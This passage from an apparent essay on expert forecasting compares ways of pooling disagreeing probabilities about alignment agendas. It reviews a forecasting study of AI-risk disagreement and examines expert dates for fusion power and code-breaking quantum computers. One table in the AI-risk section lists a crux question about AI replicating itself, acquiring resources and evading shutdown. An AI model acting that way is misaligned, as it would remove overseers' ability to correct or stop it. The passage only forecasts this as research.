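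But Gao writes that full understanding "might not even be possible" and defends it as a big bet with a big payoff. Nanda held a similar view but gave it up. Even if both gave full understanding a 10% chance, they could still disagree about whether to work on it. Christiano comes closest to giving a number. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include automatically explaining trained models' behaviour, before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He considers ambitious interpretability similar but significantly less likely to work, which implies a figure below 10%.

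Some of the disagreement is about how much time the field has. One commenter who agrees with Gao calls a research direction promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Nanda might accept that definition and still doubt that the field has ten years.

Sceptics and defenders also disagree about how much understanding is enough. Much of the opening of *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue from about late 2023, is about this question. To measure how much an explanation covers, researchers replace part of a model with the explanation, perhaps a few lines of code, and see how much of the model's performance remains. On this scale the small, old GPT-2 is most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score well and still omit everything that makes a newer model dangerous. One sceptic roughly calculated that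 a loss of about 2% would turn GPT-4 into its predecessor, GPT-3.5, so explanations would have to cover about 99%.

The defender's best example explained 77% of what one component of GPT-2 does, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation. The defender found the sceptic's point compelling but wasn't persuaded that 99% was necessary, because the important differences between two models may lie in a few crucial places. The defender would have been "notably less optimistic" if convinced that 99% was necessary.

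*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on AI risk, sorts the opposing sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The same sorting helps here. Organisers should settle definitions, such as whether a threshold is 99% or 77%, before anyone gives a number. The funder should decide moral questions, such as whether a small chance of a huge benefit is worth paying for. A pooled probability can reasonably represent only the remaining disagreements, about facts and causes.

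### One proponent and one sceptic

Suppose two experts agree on the definitions but still disagree about an agenda's chances of success. At the end of 2026, a proponent gives it a 60% chance of succeeding by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2035. A sceptic gives it 5% and 15% for the same dates, and thinks it will probably never succeed.

| | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | 60% | 85% |
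| Sceptic | 5% | 15% |
| Linear pool (average of the probabilities) | 32.5% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 22% | 50% |

Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 5% to odds of about 0.053. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product, about 0.28, which corresponds to a probability of 22%. This is lower than the linear pool because the sceptic's 5% is much further from even odds than the proponent's 60%. For 2035, the two experts are equally far from even odds in opposite directions, so both rules give 50%.

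Both rules therefore put the pooled median at the end of 2035. If the proponent's probability rises evenly from the end of 2026, her median is in the spring of 2030, and she expects the work to be finished long before 2035. The sceptic has no median. A funder who plans for success in 2035 is using a date that both experts would reject.

Averaging the two medians is worse, because the sceptic doesn't have one. If the organisers leave him out, the answer is 2030. If they enter 2100 for him, the average is about 2065, and if they enter 2200, it is about 2115. The result depends mostly on a number the organisers made up. With a larger panel, they can take the median of the medians instead, counting "never" as later than any date, but this hides how many people said "never".

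### When each rule makes sense

The linear pool suits a funder who thinks that one of the experts is roughly right but doesn't know which. If she gives each a 50% chance of being right, her probability for 2030 should be 32.5%. She can also weight the experts by their performance on seed questions instead of equally. The linear pool's result also doesn't depend on how the organisers divide time into periods.

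The logarithmic pool, which for a yes-or-no event is the same as the geometric mean of the odds, has a different advantage, which is that evidence the experts interpret the same way can be applied before or after pooling with the same result. Suppose both experts consider a new result three times as likely if the agenda will succeed by 2030 as if it won't. The proponent's probability rises to 82% and the sceptic's to 14%. The geometric mean of their new odds gives 46%, as does applying the evidence directly to the old pooled figure of 22%. With the linear pool, averaging the new probabilities gives 48%, but updating the old average gives 59%. People who treat the panel as a single forecaster who will keep learning therefore often prefer the logarithmic pool.

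The geometric mean of the odds has two weaknesses for dates. First, the result depends on how the organisers divide up the dates. If they pool three periods (by 2030, 2031 to 2035, and later or never) by taking geometric means and rescaling them to 100%, the same answers give a 25% chance of success by 2030 instead of 22%. Second, extreme answers have a large influence. If the sceptic lowered his 2030 figure from 5% to 0.1%, the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 22% to about 4%, while the linear pool would fall only from 32.5% to 30%. If he answered 0%, the geometric mean would be 0% whatever anyone else answered. Hardly anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 1% for an alignment agenda, so a pool of dates shouldn't depend on the difference.

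Organisers can also average quantiles, taking the mean of everyone's 10% dates, then of their 50% dates, and so on. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) defends this method, showing that it gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but a narrower distribution. Quantile averaging also did better on professional forecasts of American growth and inflation. Economists who forecast next year's inflation use much the same data and end up fairly close together, so averaging their probabilities (a linear pool) can easily give too wide a distribution.

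Alignment experts' forecasts may not overlap at all. Suppose that, assuming success, one expert has an 80% interval from 2029 to 2033 and another has one from 2045 to 2049. Averaging their quantiles gives an 80% interval from 2037 to 2041, a period in which both think success is very unlikely. A linear pool, which averages their probabilities for each year, keeps the two separate peaks. Averaging medians also did worse than averaging full distributions in the panels that Cooke and colleagues re-examined. Averaging quantiles is reasonable within a group of like-minded experts who all expect success, but not across experts who disagree this sharply.

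Trimming means dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging. It protects against typing errors and misread questions, but it can also remove a minority view entirely. Suppose seven proponents give probabilities for 2035 between 70% and 85%, and three sceptics give 15%, 10% and 5%. The average of all ten is 58%. If the organisers trim three answers from each end, they remove all three sceptics and the average rises to 75%.

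Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, because experts who hold separate evidence should jointly be more confident than any of them alone. Suppose two experts both start from a 20% chance of success. One sees an unpublished result that raises her estimate to 40%, and the other independently sees a different result that raises his to 40%. Their average is still 40%, but someone who knew both results would arrive at about 64%.

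The usual formula for extremising raises the pooled odds to a power such as 1.5. Here it would lower the forecast from 40% to 35%, because 40% is below 50%, even though both experts had good news. An organiser who wanted to extremise would need to ask the experts for their shared starting point and move the forecast away from that instead. Alignment researchers have little separate evidence beyond unpublished work, so it would be better to ask them to share that work and let everyone revise their forecasts.

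### Eight weeks of argument

An organiser could also try to resolve the disagreement by having the experts talk it through. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this with people who disagreed about AI risk. The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They did not estimate when an alignment agenda would be completed.

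The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. To recruit them, the institute began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

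For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material and argued on a private forum. Each participant also had a one-hour video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view, then look for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. The sceptics also questioned experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

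The estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited how politicians and the public had reacted to AI that spring rather than anything a sceptic had said. The disagreement didn't come from simple misunderstanding, because in a final survey each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately.

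The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them. The most promising cruxes became fuller questions that took about an hour each. The table shows each group's median answers to four questions. The evaluators' question took an hour and the others took ten minutes each. "Risk" means the probability of catastrophe by 2100.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it does, if it doesn't | Sceptics' risk if it does, if it doesn't |
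|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5%, 5% | 2%, 24% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

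For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Christiano and Nanda are two of the five named researchers, and the sceptics would not have changed their estimate if all five had become less worried. The evaluators' question was one of the best at bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning its answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but they gave that answer a 1% chance.

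The last row is unusual because it is a dated forecast about alignment itself, and some of the forecasters were safety researchers. It qualifies the earlier finding that nobody has asked safety researchers for dates, although it covers only one year and took ten minutes in 2023. Both groups answered 5%, but the concerned group thought a solution would reduce the risk to 2%, while the sceptics thought it would make no difference. Pooling their answers would hide this disagreement, and a funder would learn nothing about whether a solution was worth paying for.

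Much of the disagreement about risk turned out to be about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing at least one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But when asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The organisers of an alignment panel should therefore expect some experts to agree that an agenda will eventually succeed but disagree by centuries about when.

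In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader argued that if a long argument fails to move people with strong forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. Another thought the concerned group had to rely on long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while the sceptics could point to the past. Both may be right, and the study doesn't settle the question. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how divided the field is. The study does show that dozens of hours of good-faith discussion can leave a deep disagreement unchanged.

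Academics who have worked with their opponents report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said the collaboration had shifted beliefs, 24% said it hadn't and 41% said it was complicated. One explained that the pair's joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. Participants in the institute's project had no new evidence of this kind and could only exchange arguments about events years away.

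An alignment panel can look for a question that would supply the evidence. One example is whether a team will pass the audit on a smaller model by the end of 2028. The proponent gives a 70% chance of a pass, and says her estimate of success by 2035 would be 97% after a pass and 57% after a failure. The sceptic gives a 10% chance of a pass, and would move to 60% after a pass and 10% after a failure. These answers are consistent with their original estimates of 85% and 15%. The gap between the two experts would shrink from 70 points to 37 after a pass or 47 after a failure. Judging by the institute's results, few real questions will work this well, but each expert needs only a few minutes to give the three numbers.

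### What to publish

The organisers should publish a pooled curve on its own only if the experts answered the same question and their answers form a single cluster. A spread from 2032 to 2045 with most answers near the middle is ordinary uncertainty, and the linear pool represents it well. If the experts had different criteria in mind or assumed different funding, the organisers should ask again before publishing any pool.

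If the answers fall into two clusters, the organisers should publish each cluster's curve with its size and its members' reasons, and then the linear pool. The pool depends on the mix of proponents and sceptics on the panel. If they hold the same views as those in the example, a panel with seven proponents and three sceptics gives a 64% chance of success by 2035, and one with three proponents and seven sceptics gives 36%.

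Organisers would do better to define clusters by experts' answers to a crux than by their dates. If they sort experts into "early" and "late" after seeing the dates, they will always find two groups. They could instead ask everyone beforehand whether AI systems will do most alignment research by 2030, which is close to what Leike and Christiano disagree about, and report the dates separately for those who said yes and those who said no. If the two groups give the same dates, that crux doesn't explain the split, and the organisers should tell readers so. If a cluster has only one or two members, the organisers should get their permission before publishing its curve.

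A funder comparing twenty agendas will still want one number for each. The organisers should choose the pooling rule before they see any answers, because the choice can determine the decision. Suppose the funder will pay for a backup agenda if the main one has less than a 25% chance of success by 2030. The linear pool of the proponent and the sceptic gives 32.5%, so she wouldn't pay for the backup, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 22%, so she would. For a split this wide, the linear pool is the safer default because a single very low answer can't dominate it. But a funder this close to her threshold should look at both curves and consider how bad each mistake would be.

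Separate curves also let the funder revise the forecast later without calling the panel again. Suppose she started with equal trust in the two experts, and no team has succeeded by the end of 2030. The proponent had put the chance of no success by then at 40% and the sceptic at 95%, so the proponent's share of her trust should fall from 50% to about 30%. Her probability of success in the following five years is then 26%. If she had kept only the proponent's curve, it would be 62.5%.

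## Expert dates for fusion power since the 1980s

Fusion power plants would generate electricity from the energy released when light atomic nuclei join, as they do in the Sun. RAND asked its Delphi panel about fusion as early as 1964, and people in the field have long joked that it is always 30 years away. The joke can be tested by plotting the expected wait in published estimates against the year of publication. The slope would be 0 if the wait never changes, and −1 if experts had the right date from the start, since the wait would then shrink by a year every year.

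### Forty-five documents

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, ran this test on 45 documents from 1986 to 2022. They searched academic databases for fusion terms alongside phrases such as "years away" and "how many years", followed up references, and included technical reports, editorials and magazine articles. They recorded each document's estimates in years, using the midpoint when a writer gave a range. There were 23 estimates for the first demonstration plant to supply a grid and 26 for the first commercial plant, with some documents giving both.

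Takeda and colleagues fitted a straight line and a curve to each group. On the curve for demonstration plants, the expected wait rises until 2006, when it reaches 29.2 years, and then falls. For their conclusion, they read four values off this curve. Adding each value to the corresponding year below gives the date that researchers were in effect predicting.

| Year | Expected wait for first power | Implied date |
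|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and the wait has indeed not stayed at 30 years. But the expected date for fusion power, which was 2011 according to the 1992 figure, moved 19 years later in the first decade and another ten in the second. It stayed at 2040 from 2012 to 2022, which is the most encouraging result in the data, though we won't know whether 2040 is accurate until much nearer the time.

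The 1992 figure is also very weakly supported. Only one estimate for a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, a 1989 report with the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests that the writer may have been describing what people used to think. The curve passes almost exactly through this point, so its early optimism depends on that one estimate. The curve is also unsuitable for extrapolation, because extending it in both directions puts fusion zero years away in 1981 and again in 2031.

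The straight lines give less support to the conclusion. Takeda and colleagues' table gives slopes of −0.25 for demonstration plants and −0.43 for commercial ones, though one sentence of their text swaps the two. A slope of −0.25 means that for every ten years that passed, the expected date moved 7.5 years later. Neither slope is statistically distinguishable from 0, so this test doesn't rule out the joke. However, the demonstration slope is almost four standard errors away from −1, and two are usually enough to rule a value out, so researchers' dates for first power clearly slipped.

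### Jokes counted as forecasts

Takeda and colleagues counted every quotation as a forecast, including the joke. They reason that a writer can choose which number to repeat, so the number reflects the writer's own view. That may be fair when a writer quotes the joke with approval, but their table also lists a 2011 book as a forecast of 50 years, though its author wrote that he wanted "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away".

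About 11 of the 26 commercial estimates only repeat some version of the joke. Without them, the slope steepens from −0.43 to about −0.6, which is more favourable to the experts, but with only 15 estimates left it is still not statistically distinguishable from 0. Takeda and colleagues say they could not design a systematic search, so the 45 documents may not represent what researchers thought. Few of the documents explain how the dates were estimated.

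The table also mixes targets, lower limits and best guesses. It records a writer's statement in 2000 that fusion power was "still at least 25 years away" as 25 years. The writer was right, as 2025 passed without a fusion plant on any grid. A 2005 history of the American programme gave 2025 as the target date for a demonstration plant, and that target was missed. *Fusion: The Energy of the Universe* appears twice, in 2005 and 2012, and both times states that a plant could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years, which moved the date from 2035 to 2042.

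Takeda has an interest in the answer, as a co-founder and the chief strategist of the fusion engineering company Kyoto Fusioneering. He states this role in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, a collection of comments from fusion researchers updated in May 2026, where he also repeats that scientists "now" believe fusion is only 17.8 years away. That figure was for 2022. If the predicted date had held, the wait would have been about 13 years by May 2026, while a wait of 17.8 years from 2026 would put first power in 2044.

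### What fusion companies expect

Since 2021 the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has asked private companies each year when fusion will reach the grid. *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s* (Banks, 2021) reports that 23 of 35 known companies took part in the first survey. Over two-thirds of those 23 expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s, and 20% expected it in the 2040s or 2050s.

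Later surveys asked separately about the first fusion plant anywhere and about the respondent's own company. The percentages below come from the published counts where available.

| Survey | Companies | First plant anywhere by 2035 | First plant by about 2040 | Own company on the grid by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | – | Over two-thirds | – |
| 2022 | 33 | – | About 75% | – |
| 2023 | 43 | 65% | 88% | 63% |
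| 2024 | 45 | 70% | 89% | 71% |
| 2025 | 53 | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| 2026 | 56 | – | 71% | – |

In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2024* (2024), its chief executive, Andrew Holland, wrote "We have not seen timelines slip". They slipped in the 2025 survey, where the number of companies that expected the first plant between 2036 and 2040 rose from 7 to 14. If we spread the answers evenly within each band of years, the median company expected the first plant in early 2034 in the 2024 survey and in the summer of 2035 in the 2025 survey, about ten years away both times.

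The latest figure, 71%, is 18 points below the 2024 peak. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) presents it as growing confidence because it compares the figure only with "over two-thirds" in 2021. The true fall could be smaller, since the wording "by the 2030s" is loose and the number of companies that answered the question is unclear. But the answers about pilot plants changed in the same direction. According to SolarQuarter's *Private Fusion Industry Reaches $14.24 Billion Investment Milestone* (2026), 28 companies expect to have one running between 2030 and 2035, compared with 35 the year before.

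We can't tell from the totals whether anyone changed their mind, because the respondents change each year. *Record $4.48bn funding boomtime for fusion industry* (Davis, 2026) counts six new entrants and three withdrawals since 2025. When companies give up, their missed dates drop out of the totals, and new companies add new dates. The association publishes a profile of each company with its pilot-plant date, so a reader could measure slippage much better by following the same companies from one report to the next.

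### One's own plant and anyone's plant

The Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) reports that 31 companies expected to deliver power to the grid themselves by 2035, but only 24 expected any plant in the world to do so by then. These answers nearly contradict each other, because a company that expects its own plant by 2035 must also expect a first plant by 2035.

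The association explains that different companies answered different questions, which is barely possible. Of the 53 companies surveyed, 45 answered the question about the first plant, so at most eight of the 31 that expected their own plant by 2035 could have skipped it. For the explanation to be true, all eight that skipped it would have to be among the 31, the other 23 would have to have answered consistently, and at most one of the remaining 22 could have expected a rival to succeed by 2035. It is more likely that some companies gave a target for their own plant and a forecast for the whole industry.

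The question about the first plant is the better one to use, but the share of companies that give a date isn't the probability that the date will be met. If there were an even chance that at least one of the 31 companies would succeed by 2035, and their chances were equal and independent, each company would have a chance of only about 2%. But most of the companies need materials that can survive years of radiation and a way to breed tritium, a scarce fuel, so their chances are not independent and the figure for each would be higher. Even so, the 31 companies can't consistently all give their own plants better than even odds while remaining unsure as a group whether any of them will succeed.

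An alignment panel can likewise ask experts when their own team will pass the audit and when the first team will. If most experts give an earlier date for their own team than for the first team, the organisers will know that the dates are targets rather than forecasts.

### Dates that have slipped and dates still to come

Public fusion programmes have a long enough record to check. ITER, an international experiment under construction in France, is meant to show that a reactor can produce more fusion energy than is put in to heat the fuel, but it will not generate electricity.

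| Project | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| ITER starts operating | 2010s (given in 2004), then late 2020s (given in 2021) | 2035 (given in 2024) |
| European demonstration plant operates | By 2050 (given in 2012) | 2050s (given in 2019) |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems supplies the US grid | Early 2030s (given in 2025) | Early 2030s (given in September 2026) |
| Helion supplies Microsoft | 2028 (given in 2023) | 2028 (given in September 2026) |

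The industry blog Fusion Energy Insights gives the 2035 date for ITER in *FIA's 2024 report shows continued growth and a maturing fusion industry* (2024). ITER's starting date therefore slipped by roughly 20 years in the 20 years to 2024. The two private companies have not changed their dates, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026) and TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), but those dates have not arrived yet. One company in a 2023 survey may already have missed its date. Andrew Holland's slides on the survey, *The Global Fusion Industry*, report that 88% of 40 companies expected grid power in the 2030s or before, which is only possible if one of them answered "before 2025".

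*Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* (Jones, 2025) lists 2027 as the year when Commonwealth's SPARC machine should produce more fusion energy than it takes in. Helion's deadline is 2028. These are the nearest tests, and they could serve as seed questions for a fusion panel now. They would also show whether companies that miss technical milestones also miss dates for the grid.

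In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers delivered to it. This is called scientific gain, and it leaves out the electricity used to run the lasers. A power plant needs engineering gain, which counts the electricity used by all the equipment. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calculates that the facility's best result up to April 2025 would have returned about an eightieth of the electricity used, even under optimistic assumptions about converting the energy into electricity. A forecast of "net energy from fusion" by 2022 could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on which kind of gain it meant.

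Fusion researchers often blame the delays on money. Holland wrote in 2024 that fusion is hard but that, more importantly, the promised funding never came. This is plausible for the public programmes but explains the recent surveys less well, because companies' reported total funding grew from $1.9 billion in 2021 to $14.24 billion in 2026 and the expected date of the first plant did not get earlier. The companies would answer that they still have far too little. In 2025 they estimated that together they needed over $77 billion to reach the market, and the median estimate of the extra money a company needed rose from about $700 million that year to $1.2 billion in 2026. Their dates therefore depend on money they haven't raised, and the survey's questions about dates don't specify how much funding to assume.

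### Scientists outside the companies

The association surveys companies, most of which are trying to attract investors. Respondents choose a range of years, and the published results contain no probabilities, reasons or answers of "never". A structured elicitation could ask the association's exact question about the first plant to fusion scientists who hold no shares in a fusion company. It could ask them for 10%, 50% and 90% dates and the chance that no plant ever delivers power. Using the same question would show how much of any difference came from the respondents.

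Public comments by such scientists give only a rough idea of what they would answer. Tammy Ma, who directs fusion energy work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told Gizmodo that fusion is worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five", and that more funding would shorten the wait. Taken as a range, that is 2036 to 2076. The median company in 2025 expected the first plant just before that range begins. Arianna Gleason, of the SLAC laboratory in California, named materials as the biggest obstacle and gave no date. This isn't evidence of doubt, because Gizmodo had told its contributors that they needn't guess when fusion would arrive. Both scientists are independent of the companies, but they have a stake in the field because their laboratories depend on public money for fusion.

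Takeda's description of the obstacles is more cautious than his 17.8-year figure. He told Gizmodo that the main difficulty has shifted from plasma physics to making magnets, materials, fuel supply, maintenance and regulation work together, and that solving one of these problems does not solve the others. He also polled 4,000 members of the Japanese public about when fusion would first generate electricity. The most common answer, from about 27%, was within ten years, and he worries that the public may expect fusion before the industry is ready to deliver it. His list of obstacles would suit the question suggested earlier for the alignment audit, about when experts expect the last requirement to be met.

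## The annual expert survey on code-breaking quantum computers

Every year since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ have asked leading researchers how soon somebody will build a quantum computer that can break today's encryption. Their survey asks for probabilities, whereas the fusion industry's survey collects years without probabilities. The Global Risk Institute, which works on risk in financial services, publishes the results as the Quantum Threat Timeline.

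Quantum computers store information in qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can hold a combination of 0 and 1. A large enough quantum computer could find the prime factors of a very large number far faster than any ordinary computer. That would break RSA, a widely used encryption method that is secure only while nobody can find those factors. RSA-2048, the version in the survey, depends on a number with 617 digits.

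The survey is meant to help organisations decide when to replace their encryption. In its summary of the first edition, the Global Risk Institute adds the years that data must stay secret to the years an organisation needs to replace its encryption. If the total is longer than the time until a code-breaking machine arrives, some secrets will leak, because attackers can copy encrypted files now and read them later. A bank whose records must stay secret for eight years and whose replacement project takes seven is exposed if the machine arrives within 15 years. The bank therefore needs to know the probability of that more than the most likely arrival date.

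### From seven answers to two averages

Respondents estimate how likely it is that somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours. They answer for 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years ahead. Mosca and Piani (2024) explain in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* that a question about "useful" quantum computers would have been too vague.

For each horizon, respondents choose one of seven likelihoods. Each likelihood covers a range, so Mosca and Piani calculate two averages. The "pessimistic" average assumes that everybody meant the lowest probability in their chosen range, and the "optimistic" average assumes the highest. The labels are confusing because "optimistic" here means expecting the machine early, which is bad news for the bank. These are the 2024 panel's answers for ten years ahead.

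| Answer on the form | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (under 1%) | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely (under 5%) | 1% | 5% | 11 |
| Unlikely (under 30%) | 5% | 30% | 7 |
| Neither (about 50%) | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely (over 70%) | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely (over 95%) | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely (over 99%) | 99% | 100% | 0 |

Multiplying each value by the number of experts and adding the results gives totals of 596 and 1,102. Dividing these by the 32 experts gives averages of 18.6% and 34.4%, which Mosca and Piani round to 19% and 34%.

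This range reflects only the width of the answer categories, so it isn't a margin of error and doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. They disagreed a great deal. Fifteen of the 32 put the chance below 5%, and five put it above 70%. Those five account for 400 of the 596 percentage points summed for the pessimistic average, or about two-thirds. The median expert chose "unlikely", which covers everything from 5% to 30%.

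Mosca and Piani deliberately made the ranges uneven. They argue that when the damage would be severe, a risk manager cares more about whether a probability is under 1% or near 5% than about whether it is 30% or 35%. The uneven ranges suit risk managers, but the middle answer covers 40 percentage points. Mosca and Piani also point out that someone who thinks the chance is around 30% could reasonably choose either "unlikely" or "about 50%", and might switch between surveys without changing their mind. As a check, they invited exact percentages in 2024, and 12 respondents gave them.

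### The ten-year figure by edition

In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022), Mosca and Piani put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at 10–27%. Their summary of *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2024) gives only the upper figure for ten years, 31%, and only the lower figure for 15 years. The newest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, has the highest figures yet.

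| Edition | Experts | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% | 31–55% |
| 2023 | 37 | Up to 31% | From 33% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 39–62% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 51–70% |

The upper 15-year figures for 2022 and 2024 come from applying the same method to the published counts. Mosca and Piani called the upper ten-year figure for 2024 their highest so far, so the figures in all editions before 2022 must have been below 34%.

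Some readers have seen a steeper rise. Marin Ivezic, who founded a consultancy on quantum security, wrote a commentary with the same title as the newest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Ivezic, 2026). It gives the lower ten-year figure for 2024 as 14%, which makes the figure appear to double in a year. The 2024 summary by Mosca and Piani gives 19%, and lists 14% as the upper figure for five years, which is probably where the mistake came from.

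### How much of the rise is a change of mind

Part of the rise occurs because the ten-year window ends later in each survey. It ended in 2032 for the 2022 survey and in 2035 for the 2025 survey, so an expert whose views never changed would still raise her ten-year answer every year. A fair comparison uses the same target year. The 2022 panel gave 10–27% for 2032. The 2024 panel gave 5–14% for 2029 and 19–34% for 2034, and a straight line between those answers gives 13–26% for 2032. The experts' estimates had hardly changed in two years, although the published ten-year figure had risen by seven or eight points. Mosca and Piani compare all their editions this way and find rough agreement, especially among people who took part every time.

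The 2024 panel's answers imply a 23–40% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2035, and the 2025 panel gave 28–49%. Slightly more than half of the latest rise therefore remains after allowing for the year that passed between surveys. That remaining rise is equivalent to moving the whole curve about a year and a half earlier.

But the 2024 and 2025 panels weren't the same people. The *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* (Mosca and Piani, 2022) had answers from nearly fifty experts, and the number has fallen every year since. At least six people left between 2024 and 2025. If they were the six with the lowest answers and nobody joined, the other 26 would have averaged 23–42% for ten years ahead in 2024. A year later, without any of them changing their mind, they would have averaged 28–48%, almost exactly the published result. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all the people who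 left were the strongest doubters, but the averages alone can't rule it out.

Because turnover can distort the trend, Mosca and Piani publish separate results for people who have answered every survey. There were 20 such people in 2022 and 14 in 2024. Comparing the answers of experts who took part in both 2024 and 2025 would test for a change of mind far better than comparing the two averages. More of the academics on the panel have also joined or founded companies, so a professor who has been on it since 2019 may have gained a financial interest by 2024.

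Ivezic somewhat overstates a different worry about the small panel, that two or three people choosing a different answer could produce a change big enough to make headlines. On a panel of 26, one expert who moves from "unlikely" to "about 50%" adds 1.5 points to the upper average and one point to the lower. It would take nine or ten such moves to produce the whole 15-point rise in the upper figure, and who answers matters more than how a few undecided experts round their estimates.

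The experts also had good reasons to revise their dates. Physical qubits make many errors, so engineers have to combine many of them into each reliable qubit. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits, but in May 2025 Craig Gidney published an estimate of under one million. Google had also shown an error-corrected qubit that lasted more than twice as long as its best physical one. Ivezic reports that the respondents cited both Gidney's estimate and Google's result.

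If machines doubled in size every year, a twentyfold cut in the hardware needed would bring the date forward by more than four years, yet the panel's curve moved by only a year and a half. The experts may already have expected methods that need less hardware, or they may think the number of qubits is only one of several obstacles. Machines that use neutral atoms as qubits run slowly, for example, so one could have enough qubits and still miss the 24-hour limit.

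### The dip in 2022 and 2023

Ivezic reports that, according to the 2025 edition, the surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than the next two did. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to experts lowering their expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital became scarcer and some research programmes paused. On this account, the 2025 answers resume the earlier trend at a faster pace.

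In 2022 they suggested instead that the 2021 answers might have been "extra optimistic", in line with what the experts had said about funding. That explanation treats 2021 as the unusual year, while the later one treats 2022 and 2023 as unusual. The evidence for a pandemic effect is weak. When asked in 2022 how the pandemic and the war in Ukraine would affect progress, the experts gave widely varying answers, and some expected a speed-up. Turnover among respondents doesn't fully explain the dip either, because the 20 people who had answered every survey also gave unusual answers in 2021.

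### Results that arrive after the survey closes

An annual survey is partly out of date when it appears because other groups announce results while respondents are still answering. In 2024, most respondents replied before some significant trapped-ion experiments became public. The 2025 report is dated 9 March 2026, and Ivezic lists several papers that appeared in the weeks after its survey closed, including one that cut the estimated hardware requirement below 100,000 physical qubits under aggressive assumptions. He doesn't blame the experts, who couldn't have cited unpublished work, but concludes that expert opinion lags when a field moves this fast.

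He would rather track engineering measures, such as the number of reliable qubits and how many operations a machine can complete, and he has designed a framework for doing so. This would catch a new result immediately, but estimating how quickly the machines will improve would still take judgment. Alignment researchers have less to track, since they have no accepted measure comparable to the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048.

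The fixed question has also become dated. Many systems now use elliptic-curve encryption instead of RSA, and Ivezic estimates that breaking it takes roughly half as many physical qubits as breaking RSA. Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, calls the focus on RSA-2048 "materially misguided" because elliptic-curve encryption looks vulnerable much earlier. The survey has never asked about it. Mosca and Piani kept their question the same so that the answers would stay comparable, but as a result the bank may be planning around the wrong date.

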